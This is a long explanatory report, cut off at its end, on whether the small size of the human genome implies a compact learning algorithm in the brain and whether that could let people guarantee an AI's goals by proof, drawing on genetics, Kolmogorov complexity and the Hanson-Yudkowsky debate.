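# The genome information bound: simple learning algorithms, complex learned models and alignment by proof

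## What does the genome argument say, and what does it leave unsaid?

The genome information bound is an argument about how complicated the innate part of intelligence can be. Every human being begins as a single cell, and the DNA in that cell carries less information than a modern operating system takes up on a disk. Whatever the genome contributes to the brain's ability to learn has to fit within that limit. Some researchers in artificial intelligence infer that intelligence has a compact core, which people could one day write down and study as mathematics. This leads easily to the hope that people could also prove things about machines built around such a core, including what those machines would try to do.

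The larger hope is that the limit on how much information a genome can hold might help researchers write proofs in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Alignment researchers mostly rely on tests, which sample a system's behaviour in the situations somebody thought to try, whereas a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow.

### Two hundred lines of code and 350 gigabytes

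The argument is easy to misread without distinguishing the learning algorithm from the model it produces. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, illustrate the difference. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) contains the complete algorithm for one in a single file of 200 lines of Python. The file includes code that splits text into units, a network much like GPT-2 (a language model OpenAI released in 2019), a routine that calculates how each adjustable number in the network affects its errors, a rule for adjusting those numbers, and a loop that repeats the adjustment over a set of documents. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. At fifty characters a line, the script is about ten kilobytes, or four printed pages.

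Engineers call the adjustable numbers weights, and training sets their values. Karpathy wrote his script for teaching. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020 along broadly the same lines, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 gigabytes, about 35 million times the size of the script. Whatever GPT-3 has learned about French grammar or chess openings is stored in these weights, not in the training code.

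The code side, which this report calls the learner, consists of the learning algorithm, its architecture, its initial settings and the signals that train it, as they are before any experience. The learned model is the knowledge, concepts, skills and goals that the learner has after experience. A language model stores these in its weights, and an animal stores them in its synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Animals' innate drives, such as hunger, pain and the social instincts, are signals that reward, punish or direct learning. They are part of the learner because they exist before any experience.

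Under the genome bound, the innate design of the brain's learner cannot need more information than the genome carries. The bound does not limit the learned model, which includes knowledge that people do not inherit, such as French.

### What "short" and "proved" mean here

To call a learner short, one needs a way of measuring it. The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. Mathematicians also call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity and write it as

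K_L(x) = min { |p| : L(p) = x }

where x is the object written out as a string of bits, p is a program in the language L, and |p| is the length of that program in bits. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, since a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a description length of about a million bits, because no program does much better than quoting the record in full. The first million digits of pi look every bit as disorderly as the coin flips, and yet a short program prints them.

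The choice of language matters. A routine for solving systems of linear equations is a small project in plain Basic and a single line in a language with matrix algebra built in. Moving from a language L to a language M changes the description length of any object by at most a constant c, which depends on the two languages and stays the same for every x:

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c

The constant is roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. It hardly matters for very long strings, but it might matter for a genome, because the "language" in which DNA acts as a program is the chemistry of a living cell.

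No procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of every object, but any program that produces an object gives an upper bound on that length. The argument uses the genome as an upper bound of this kind. It does not establish how far below that bound the shortest description lies.

A specification is a precise formal statement of what a system must or must not do. For a program that sorts lists of numbers, it might require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, with no number larger than the one after it. A guarantee is a theorem that the system meets its specification under stated assumptions, for instance that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. The theorem covers all of the infinitely many possible lists, while testing covers only the lists that someone tries.

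Steering by proof means designing a system so that a proof guarantees which goals it pursues, instead of relying on tests alone. Sorting is an easy example because anyone can write down what "sorted" means, but nobody has an equally precise definition of caring about people's interests.

### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human genome is small.
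2. The brain's innate design must fit in the genome.
3. So the learner is short: it has a small description length. (Disputed.)
4. So a clean theory of the learner may exist, meaning a compact mathematical account of learning and agency from which people could derive guarantees. (Disputed.)
5. So people might steer what the learner produces, its goals included, by proof. (Disputed.)

The first two steps are claims about biology, which biologists can check with standard methods. Each of the three steps that begin with "so" needs a premise in addition to the biology, and the short form of the argument leaves these premises out.

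Inferring a short learning algorithm from a small genome requires assuming that the genome supplies nearly all of the innate design. But DNA sits in an egg cell full of working machinery, and the embryo then grows in a womb. If those surroundings supply much of the design, the genome's size is a poor guide to the algorithm's length. The inference also requires specifying what the algorithm is short compared with, because it could be short compared with an adult brain and still be far too long for anyone to read.

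The inference from a short learning algorithm to a clean theory assumes that short things are easy to understand, but description length doesn't measure how long people need to understand something. Language models cast doubt on this assumption. Their learning algorithm fits on four pages that anyone can download, yet no one has derived from it a compact theory that predicts what knowledge or goals a network will have after training. Such a theory may still come, and the brain's learning algorithm may turn out to be tidier, but short code has not been enough so far.

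A theory of the learner also may not give people control over the models it produces. It might establish that a learner will get good at predicting whatever data it receives without determining what goals the learner will acquire. Human beings share nearly the same innate design, yet some become monks and others pickpockets. To control a model's goals by proof, people would need a theory that extends to the learned model and identifies its goals.

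If a step in the argument failed, that would rule out only one route to guarantees. Someone might still prove useful things about a long, messy learning algorithm, or about a trained model without a theory of how training produced it.

### Where the dispute comes from

The best-known statement of the genome argument comes from the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, held at the trading firm Jane Street in June of that year. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, debated whether a small team could build an AI that improves so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and he cited the genome to support the idea that AI lacks only a few ingredients.

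He estimated that the genome has about 30,000 genes and holds 750 megabytes, at least 90 percent of it probably junk. He said that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, then a recent Microsoft operating system. Taken at face value, his discount for junk leaves at most 75 megabytes, about as much as the text of 75 thick books. That is little information for specifying an organ that can do physics, though it would be a lot for a theory to contain.

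Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights, each on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and certainly not a thousand. He did not expect the theory to fill 75 books. He based the guess on looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and estimating how much was missing, not on the genome, and he described it as one of the more intuitive parts of his case. The inference from a short learner to a clean theory therefore had separate and weaker support than the genome argument.

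His second argument for compactness compares humans with chimpanzees, which diverged about five million years ago and have almost the same brain areas. He thought this was too little time for evolution to add much complex machinery, so whatever lets humans do science must be a small addition to the design. If that is right, it limits how much the two species differ, but the design they share could still be arbitrarily complex.

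Hanson did not contest the gene count. He saw the dispute as one between architecture and content, and he argued for content. He thought a mind is powerful because it holds a vast stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. He compared it with New York, which works because of the people and businesses already there. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few people. He also cited Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Its growth petered out, and both Lenat and Hanson thought this was because it did not know enough. Yudkowsky answered that Lenat had since spent years loading knowledge into a successor called Cyc, which had not taken off either.

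Hanson's distinction between architecture and content roughly matches the one between learner and learned model. But he counted as content much that human brains have inherited over millions of years of animal evolution. Anything inherited through DNA is part of the learner, so the genome bound covers it. His case is strongest for what people acquire after birth and pass on through culture, which the bound does not limit.

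Language models have since provided some evidence for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The recipe for training them is short, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but it produces little of use without an enormous quantity of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense.

A year later, Chris Hallquist discussed the genome passage in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* (2012). He was a friendly critic who had just donated to the Singularity Institute. He found the argument from the small genome more plausible than the claim that the brain looks simple from outside, especially if Yudkowsky meant Kolmogorov complexity. He still rejected the conclusion, arguing that brains also take in information from their surroundings as they develop, and that a design may be compact because it reuses parts cleverly rather than because it follows any deep principle.

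Part of this exchange rests on a transcription error. Hallquist worked from his own *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, in which Yudkowsky asserts that the brain probably involves a thousand deep mathematical insights. In the full transcript, Yudkowsky says that people cannot claim a thousand. Moments later, in both versions, he gives an estimate of about ten, which makes sense only if the earlier statement was negative. Hallquist therefore wrongly attributed to Yudkowsky a belief in very many insights. The correction does little to weaken the objection about clever reuse, which works about as well against ten insights as against a thousand.

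The argument came back in 2025 in "Foom & Doom 1", an essay by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI. Byrnes holds that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. For readers who doubt this, he argues that the algorithm of the whole brain must still be simple enough to fit in the genome. A footnote puts the number of genes at about 25,000 and adds that they must also specify the rest of the body. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with this one brain design, unmodified. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

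Byrnes also believes that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far outdoes humans at nearly everything. He states this in the essay without arguing for it, and the genome argument does not depend on it.

Even people who think the learner explains intelligence disagree about which part of it matters. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, champions the view that the brain's special ingredient is its reward functions, not its architecture. If he is right, a theory of the cortex's algorithm could be correct and elegant and still miss the part of the learner that has most to do with goals.

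Byrnes draws alarming conclusions from the compact core. He thinks that once researchers have a version that does anything impressive, zero to thirty person-years of further work could take them to superintelligence, and that training a system to human level might need only one gaming graphics card. He hopes that attempts to reverse-engineer the cortex keep failing until someone has a plan for making such a system safe. He expects that, without a conceptual breakthrough, it would be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies. So one can accept that the genome is small and the learner compact, and even expect people to work out how the learner operates, while denying that any of this gives them control over its goals.

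Neither Yudkowsky's remarks at Jane Street nor Byrnes's essay covers all five steps. Both give the least support to the last step, from a clean theory to goals steered by proof.

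## How much information can the genome give the brain's learning machinery?

Working out the genome's raw size takes one multiplication. DNA is a chain of units called bases, which come in four kinds, so naming one base takes 2 bits. The chain is double, but each base determines the one opposite it, and the second strand adds nothing. With about 3.1 billion base pairs, this gives

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

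The 750 megabytes that Yudkowsky quoted at Jane Street comes from the same calculation with a rounded number of bases. Each person carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies differ at about one base in a thousand, so listing the differences adds only a few megabytes.

But 775 megabytes is the most information that a sequence of this length could hold. The part that matters for building a brain is smaller and harder to estimate.

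### How much of the sequence matters

A file compressor would shrink the sequence somewhat. Around half of the human genome descends from transposons, stretches of DNA that copied themselves into new places, and a compressor can store one copy and note how the others differ. But most of these copies are old and have picked up their own mutations, which the compressor has to record. It also has to keep every base, including those that could change without affecting the body. So the compressed size is only a loose upper bound on the amount of design information in the genome.

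Biologists get a closer estimate by looking for the places where mutations do harm. People and animals with a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants, so over millions of years those places change less than the rest. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored each position by how much it had changed. As a baseline for DNA on which selection does not act, they used ancestral repeats, the remains of transposons that mammals inherited from a distant common ancestor. The human genome had many more slow-changing positions than these repeats would predict, and from the surplus they estimated that selection preserves at least 332 million bases, or 10.7 percent of the genome. The size of the surplus doesn't show which positions belong to it, and they could identify only 101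 million of these bases individually.

At 2 bits each, 332 million bases come to 83 megabytes.

The percentage depends partly on the genome length used. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, divides the same 332 million bases by 2.85 billion and gets 11.6 percent. He also points out that the method ignores known differences in mutation rate along the chromosomes. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, had earlier estimated the constrained portion at about 253 million bases, or 63 megabytes. They compared genomes in pairs and looked for a shortage of insertions and deletions, whereas Christmas and colleagues scored changes base by base.

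Any comparison across many species will miss DNA that became useful recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* found that selection preserves 267,410 binding sites for regulatory proteins in primates but not in other placental mammals. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* by using differences among living people. Harmful mutations tend to stay rare, so the balance of rare and common variants shows how much harm mutations do, after accounting for population history and mutation rates. They inferred that mutations do harm in about 7 to 9 percent of the noncoding genome, the part that does not encode proteins. That is 54 to 70 megabytes, and protein-coding DNA would add about 7 more.

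This total is close to those from cross-species comparison, which is somewhat reassuring, but the methods do not pick out the same bases. The 5 percent of noncoding sites that changed least across species contain fewer than a fifth of the harmful mutations that Di and colleagues inferred.

Counting 2 bits for every preserved base probably overstates the information. Cells read protein-coding DNA in three-base words, and the 64 possible words have only 21 meanings (20 amino acids and "stop"), so each carries at most 4.4 bits about the protein rather than 6. For reasons like this, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, expect less than 2 bits per base in preserved regions. But they also think that regions with no detectable selection could hold a considerable amount in total, if selection biases a great many bases very slightly. So 83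 megabytes is a reasonable estimate that could be too high or too low. Of the numbers so far, only the 775 megabytes is a strict limit on what the sequence can hold.

### The brain's share

Some of those 83 megabytes concern kidneys and bones, but the genome doesn't store the brain's information separately. Neurons and muscles, for example, may both use a gene for a protein that stiffens cells. The genes that Christmas and colleagues found best preserved help process RNA, the working copies of genes, and help shape the embryo. Both processes involve the brain and the rest of the body. Because organs use some of the same information, the amounts they each use add up to more than the total.

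"The brain's share" could mean all the DNA whose loss would damage the brain, which may be most of the 83 megabytes, or only the DNA that affects nothing else, which is surely far less. A cautious upper bound has to use the broader meaning. If a third of the preserved bases mattered to the brain, that share would be about 28 megabytes, and if a tenth did, about 8. These fractions are only illustrations.

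The brain's learning machinery takes less information to specify than the whole brain. Much of the genetic information a neuron uses keeps it alive, and a software copy of the brain's learning rule would not need instructions for metabolizing sugar. The brain also controls breathing and other reflexes that work without learning. The genome figures do not establish that the learner takes up only a few megabytes, though this is plausible.

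### A ceiling from natural selection

We can also estimate how much information natural selection could have put in the genome, without looking at the sequence. Yudkowsky tried this in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He counted one bit for each halving of the possibilities. If two parents have 16 children and only 2 survive to breed, selection has cut the candidates to an eighth, which is 3 bits. For mammals he assumed about 1 bit per generation in total across the whole gene pool.

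Most of that bit goes on upkeep. When a cell copies its DNA for the next generation, it gets about one base in a hundred million wrong, and most errors that have any effect do harm. Yudkowsky relied on a well-known principle of population genetics, "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills its carrier at once costs one death. A mutation that gives each carrier a 0.01 percent chance of dying will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it kills one of them, so it costs one death too. Every meaningful base is therefore equally expensive to protect, however little it matters. With 1 bit of selection and an error rate of 10⁻⁸, Yudkowsky concluded that mammals could protect about 10⁸ bases, and

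10⁸ × 2 bits = 25 megabytes

In the comments he applied the limit to the brain, whose core learning algorithms would have to fit in 25 megabytes.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected there that evolution duplicates stretches of DNA and then modifies them, so a genome can contain far more working DNA than selection chose base by base. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that copying errors still threaten every working base, however it arose, so the limit on the total amount of working DNA would hold.

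Yudkowsky tested the argument behind the 25-megabyte figure by writing a simulation of mating and selection, and the results did not match the argument. Another commenter, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the entire genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a note to the post advising readers not to cite the calculation. He kept the broader view, which he credited to the biologist George Williams, that selection can maintain only a limited amount of complexity. The 25-megabyte figure did not come up at Jane Street four years later.

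A wiki page on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, explains the flaw. One mutation may cost one death, but one death can remove many mutations. Recombination, the shuffling of parents' DNA in sexual reproduction, gives some offspring more harmful mutations than others. If the average genome carries m of them, individuals typically differ from the average by about √m. Suppose that only the less burdened half of the population breeds. The average then falls by roughly √m per generation, while copying errors add μG new mutations, where μ is the error rate per base and G is the number of meaningful bases. The burden is stable when

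μG ≈ √m

Even if all 3.1 billion bases matter, errors add only about 31 mutations per generation. Selection can remove 31 per generation once the average genome carries about a thousand, which is a small fraction of its bases. A genome cannot carry more mutations than it has bases, so the largest genome that selection can maintain is on the order of 1/μ², or 10¹⁶ bases. Without recombination, the limit is on the order of 1/μ, which is Yudkowsky's 10⁸. The physicist David MacKay had already derived both results in a 2003 textbook on information theory.

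MacKay's model makes two assumptions that favor evolution, that selection always eliminates the worst half and that each mutation does its damage independently of the others. Robert Worden, whose 1995 paper was a source for Yudkowsky's speed limit, calls the second assumption unrealistic in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), a postscript to that paper. He also defends his original limit, under which the genetic information expressed in any one part of an organism, such as the brain, can typically grow by only a small fraction of a bit per generation. According to the LessWrong wiki page, his limit for a species as a whole is roughly one bit per generation.

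Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that does not need MacKay's assumptions. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds of where evolution ends up:

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂ [ψ(u) / φ(u)]

where ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection, φ(u) is its probability without selection, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If selection forces n bases to be particular letters and leaves the rest to chance, D comes to 2n bits, as one would hope. In one generation, D for the whole population can grow by at most

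k × N × C

where N is the population size, k is 2 if selection acts on both parents, and C is the cost of selection, a measure in bits of how unequally individuals reproduce. The early limits had no factor of N. They came from models in which selection is so strong that it dictates the outcome, and in those models it wastes most of its effort on how fast a gene spreads when only the final result counts.

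With a population of 10,000 and a modest cost of 0.03 bits, the bound is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that could add up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was surely strong and some of it later reversed. Worden could be right that real evolution is slow, but the theorem allows it to have been hundreds of times faster than Yudkowsky assumed.

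Weak selection is also efficient at maintaining information. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues gave a population of 40 individuals 1,000 places in the genome where one variant was slightly better than the other. Selection maintained only 0.088 bits at each place, but 88 bits altogether. The amount of selection required, also measured in bits, was about a thousandth of a bit per generation. They find that under weak selection, a population of N individuals with an error rate of μ can maintain roughly N/μ bits for each bit of selection per generation. With 10,000 individuals and an error rate of 10⁻⁸, that is 10¹² bits, well over a hundred times the capacity of the human genome. Interactions between genes would lower the figure, and no one has yet found a general limit on how much information selection can maintain. For now, selection gives no tighter limit than the raw size of the genome.

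This also weakens one reading of Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees five million years ago, or about 200,000 human generations. At 1 bit per generation, they could have gained only 25 kilobytes of new design since then, just over twice the size of Karpathy's script. At 600 bits per generation, the limit is 15 megabytes. The human addition may still be small, but a limit on the rate of evolution can't prove that it is.

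### Why the genome cannot be a wiring list

All of these figures are tiny next to the brain's wiring. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. A list that named the partner neuron at each synapse would need log₂(86 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 bits per entry:

10¹⁴ × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

That is nearly 600,000 times the raw genome.

Other assumptions change the ratio, but the list of connections still far exceeds the genome's capacity. Most neurons connect to near neighbours, so *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) allows 20 bits to pick a partner from a million local cells, which shrinks the list to 250 terabytes. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses standard 64-bit integers and gets 1.3 × 10¹⁶ bits, about two million times the genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, although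 its figure of up to 10¹⁵ bits is only about 160,000 times the genome's capacity.

The genome therefore encodes rules by which a brain grows, rather than a list of its wiring. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes one way engineers have imitated it in software, in which a small network generates all the connection strengths of a larger one.

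The ratio does not show that experience must supply nearly everything in the brain, though people sometimes take it as evidence of this. The lungs have several hundred million air sacs, and a list of their positions would not fit in the genome either, but those positions aren't learned. Similarly, repeated growth rules and a good deal of chance could produce a wiring diagram too large to list in the genome, even in a brain that never learned anything.

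The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to specify all its wiring. Its 302 neurons have about 7,000 synapses, and a list of them takes around 7 kilobytes, which would fit thousands of times over in its genome of 100 million bases. Yet the worm still learns. Measuring how much of a brain comes from learning requires studying what it can do before and after experience. The maximum size of the learned part has to be calculated separately.

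The table converts bases at 2 bits each.

| Estimate | Size | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw genome | 775 MB | 3.1 billion base pairs, every one of them counted |
| Yudkowsky at Jane Street, 2011 | at most 75 MB | 750 MB, of which at least 90 percent is junk |
| Christmas and colleagues | 83 MB | 332 million bases that changed unusually little across 240 mammals |
| Rands and colleagues | 63 MB | 253 million bases, from a shortage of insertions and deletions |
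| Di and colleagues | 54–70 MB | Mutations do harm in 7–9 percent of the genome; noncoding DNA only |
| Yudkowsky, 2007 (withdrawn) | 25 MB | 1 bit of selection per generation; each death removes one mutation |
| Hledík and colleagues | 75 MB gained in a million generations | Weak, steady selection in a population of 10,000; possible in theory, unlikely in fact |
| Explicit wiring list | 450 TB | 10¹⁴ synapses, 36 bits to name each partner |

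## Does a small genome prove that the learning algorithm is small?

The genome holds 775 megabytes if every base counts and perhaps 83 if only the preserved ones do. The genome bound claims that this also limits the size of the learner, which critics doubt. Most of their objections are partly right, but they weaken the idea that the learner is one tidy algorithm more than they weaken the limit on its size.

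### DNA needs a cell to read it

A string of DNA letters does nothing on its own. *The genome is not a computer program* (2008), a blog post by a biologist who had also written commercial laboratory software, argues that the genome is nothing like a program, because the chemistry of interacting molecules carries out the difficult processes in a cell. The "language" of DNA includes the folding of proteins, the ribosomes that build them, and an egg cell with its machinery already running, so lizard DNA in a human egg would probably not grow into a lizard.

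A file's size can greatly understate the complexity of the program it starts. For example, one version of Tetris fits in a 6.5-kilobyte file. Someone could cut that to zero by writing an operating system that starts Tetris whenever it opens an empty file, but the operating system would then contain the game's design. If the cell contains the brain's design in the same way, we can learn little about the size of the learning algorithm from the size of the genome.

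It helps to write the claim out. Measured in an ordinary programming language such as Python,

K(learner) ≤ |genome| + c

where |genome| is the genome's size and c is the length of a program that simulates the relevant chemistry and describes the fertilised egg. Given the genome, this program would grow a simulated newborn with the learner inside it. It would be hopelessly slow, but description length ignores running time.

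Nobody has written such a program, so nobody knows c, but there are reasons to think it is fairly small. The laws of physics behind chemistry are compact. The egg is complicated, but the mother's body built it by following a genome almost identical to the child's, and that genome already includes the instructions for ribosomes and for the enzymes that copy DNA. So the genome, unlike Tetris, encodes much of its own interpreter. In one online discussion, a commenter guessed that c was at most 1 to 10 megabytes. That would hardly change the limit of 775 megabytes, but it would matter more to the estimate of 83 megabytes.

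A small genome could also be misleading if the interpreter that reads it were specialized for building intelligence. Garzillo and Trautteur (2012), in *Preventing a paradigm shift*, defend the view of DNA as a program. They maintain that the cell's machinery is entirely computational, and they treat the interpreter that expresses the genes as the crucial notion. This interpreter is very general. Drug companies make human insulin by putting the human gene into bacteria, which have no brains. The basic machinery for reading DNA is far older than any nervous system, so evolution cannot have tuned it to intelligence. Most of what evolution later added for brains is in the genome, where the bound counts it.

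The constants of physics, which someone once suggested might contain the learning algorithm's design, hold only about a thousand bits, counting a couple of dozen constants at twelve digits each. The same constants also produce oak trees, so they aren't specific to brains.

A related objection treats the genome as a seed. In the game Minecraft, a short number generates an enormous landscape, and embryonic development might likewise turn a little DNA into a great deal of brain. Byrnes has answered that this kind of procedural generation cannot supply useful design for free. Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, and specifying it takes 100 bits. The player would have to try roughly 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find a world that contains it. In general, if a fraction p of all seeds gives a useful result, finding one takes about

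log₂(1/p) bits

of selection, however complicated the route from seed to result. Protein folding makes the right DNA hard to recognise, but it does not make the right DNA any more common.

Byrnes gives the example of a connection between two small groups of neurons that reduces the energy the body burns to keep warm when a person is malnourished. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins makes that connection more likely than a useless one, such as a link from malnourishment to goosebumps, so the genome must use some bits to specify it. Game designers face a similar difficulty when they generate content, because producing variety is easy but judging which results are good is a separate task. *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (2023), which applies Kolmogorov complexity to generated game content, points out that writing a useful measure of quality takes a deep understanding of the domain.

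Some designs take fewer bits to evolve than others, though. A talk at the University of Oxford presented evidence that development is biased toward simplicity. In flowering plants, for example, complex leaf shapes turn into simple ones much more often than the reverse. For simple forms p is large, so they need few bits. This is consistent with the accounting, since simple forms also have short descriptions. A highly regular brain could therefore have taken few bits to evolve.

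So the interpreter objection is mathematically correct. The interpreter adds an unknown constant to the upper bound on the learning algorithm's size, but there is no sign that this constant includes a design for intelligence.

### The womb and the world

The environment is a more serious source of information. Since the late 1980s the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have argued that the genome omits information that the environment reliably provides. Every child will encounter solid objects that fall when dropped, so a child can develop a working sense of physics without the genome encoding everything about space, time and causation. Hallquist, who also raised this objection, noted that some fairly basic features of the brain need outside cues to develop.

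We can state this exactly. Write K(B | E) for the length of the shortest program that produces a brain B when the surroundings E are available as free input. Then, apart from a small correction,

K(B) ≤ K(B | E) + K(E)

The genome limits only K(B | E), the description length of the brain given its surroundings. The surroundings can be much more complex than the genome, so K(B), the full description length of the brain, can also be much larger than the genome.

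This is a large concession for an adult brain, but the genome bound never covered what adults have learned. A newborn is a better test, because it can already learn but has had little input from the outside world. The womb supplies food, warmth and oxygen, but these are more like a power supply than a blueprint. Similarly, lungs need air at the right pressure to grow properly, but we wouldn't say they learn their shape from the air. The mother's body also grew from a genome much like the child's, so the design of the womb is not an independent source of information.

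Some cues do carry information, but usually not much. How often a mother rat licks her pups affects how strongly they respond to stress later in life. But the licking selects among responses that the rat's biology already allows. A cue that determines which of two outcomes occurs carries one bit, even if both outcomes are complex.

The best reply is that an engineer could give an artificial learner the same surroundings. A learner can see objects fall on video as well as in person. A machine that reached human-level thinking from a few years of video would be what its builders wanted, even though some of the necessary information came from the video. So K(B | E), which the genome limits, is the right quantity to consider when building a learner.

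This works better for physics than for culture. Gravity is the same whether or not anyone is learning about it, but parents change how they speak to small children and choose picture books with one animal on each page. Human surroundings contain a lot that other people designed to help learners. If the brain's learning algorithm depends on such help, anyone who copies the algorithm also has to find out which parts of the help matter and supply them.

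### Instructions that act on what a brain has learned

One online critic of the genome argument suggested that evolution could edit circuits after experience has shaped them, whereas the usual view is that the genome builds a learner and then leaves it to run. For example, the genome might contain an instruction to copy the structure of one brain region into another, or to join half of one learned circuit to a different one.

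Such instructions could be very short. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky counted 52 major areas on each side of the cortex, or 104 in total. Naming one of them takes log₂(104) ≈ 6.7 bits, so naming a source and a destination takes about 14. Given general machinery for copying, those 14 bits could reproduce a circuit with an enormous number of synapses, all set by experience. The critic compared this to programming in a high-level language with the whole environment as its standard library.

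The genome still limits the size of the learner, because 14 bits of instruction take up 14 bits of DNA. The objection shows that each bit can have a large effect, but it doesn't increase the number of bits. It does mean that the learner includes more than a learning rule. An engineer who discovered only the cortex's learning rule would still lack the schedule of later operations on whatever the rule had produced.

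How much of this happens in real brains is unclear. The critic described what evolution could do but gave no known case of one region copying another. The genome would also have to locate the right circuit in advance. That seems feasible when the circuit always forms in the same place, such as where the nerves from the eyes arrive, but much harder for a concept that could end up anywhere. A milder version, in which a small innate contribution steers the learning and the community supplies the rest, looks more secure. For example, people seem to have an inborn readiness to notice snakes and spiders, and they quickly learn to fear a particular kind if the adults around them do.

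### A ceiling that may not have shaped anything

Much of the genome appears to be unused. Scientific American's *Three reasons why junk DNA makes evolutionary sense* cites salamanders as evidence. Some have at least ten times as much DNA as people but are not ten times as complex. The article also argues that a fully functional genome would suffer too many harmful mutations, but recombination makes this argument less convincing. Still, if so much of the genome is unused, its size is an odd explanation for the brain's compact design.

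DNA that encodes no protein can still be used. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that the genes themselves matter less than how cells turn them on and off, which depends partly on noncoding DNA. So the counts of 25,000 or 30,000 genes that Byrnes and Yudkowsky cite are a poor measure of how much design the genome contains. Even counting preserved bases can miss some of it. One of Hallquist's readers described an experiment on a stretch of noncoding DNA that zebrafish need to develop. The human counterpart kept the fish alive, even though its sequence is almost completely different. Findings like this could raise the estimate above 83 megabytes, but never above 775.

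In a published conversation with Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, said that humans face a "genomic bottleneck", meaning that each person has to work out again what their parents already knew. He thought that a looser bottleneck would have left people less able to handle novel tasks. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, disagreed in a 2021 comment on the conversation. He wrote that the genome's size cannot be a tight constraint because most of the genome is junk, and that evolution would have used the space if passing on more information had been worthwhile.

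Another commenter replied that the abundance of junk DNA shows only that copying DNA takes little energy, not how much selection is needed to maintain useful DNA, since junk needs none. Wentworth accepted the point but did not think it amounted to a bottleneck. He argued that each gene has to benefit the organism enough for selection to maintain it, but that the benefit required does not rise as the number of useful genes grows.

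Ngo ended up with a broader definition. Getting knowledge from a parent's brain into DNA is hard, getting it from DNA into a child's brain is also hard, and having a large genome has disadvantages. He agreed with Wentworth that the disadvantages of a large genome were probably not the main reason.

None of this weakens the genome bound, because an upper limit holds whether or not it caused what it limits. Clothes in a half-empty suitcase take up no more space than the suitcase has, even if its size had no influence on what was packed. Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's arguments rely only on the limit. Ngo's claim about why people are good at novel tasks is causal, and the difficulty of writing experience into DNA may be a sufficient cause.

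The distinction does cost the argument something. If the limit never pressed on evolution, it gave evolution no reason to be economical, and a brain design that had no need to be economical might be a sprawling one. Wentworth offered a different reason to expect compactness. Suppose a design works as long as M bases out of N have the right letters, while the others can be anything. Then the number of genomes that produce it is

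4^(N − M)

and every base the design can do without makes it four times as common. A blind search is therefore more likely to stumble on compact designs, even with plenty of room to spare. Wentworth called this a quick sketch, and it favours designs with few essential letters, which need not be designs that people would find simple.

### Skills that come with the genome

Ngo mentioned that baby deer walk shortly after birth. Spiders build webs without being taught. So the genome can encode skills as well as ways of acquiring them, and some of its limited space must go to skills. Innate skills count as part of the learner, but they may make up most of it, with a small general learning algorithm or none at all.

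Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a small "genome" can hold. They used two artificial neural networks. The larger one performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one represents the genome and generates the larger one's connections. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits, a little like the molecular tags on real neurons. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

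To find a good small network, they first trained the large one on its task for a few steps. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it could, rebuilt the large network from its output, and trained again from there. After many rounds, the rebuilt network could do the task before any further training. The aim was to keep the sum
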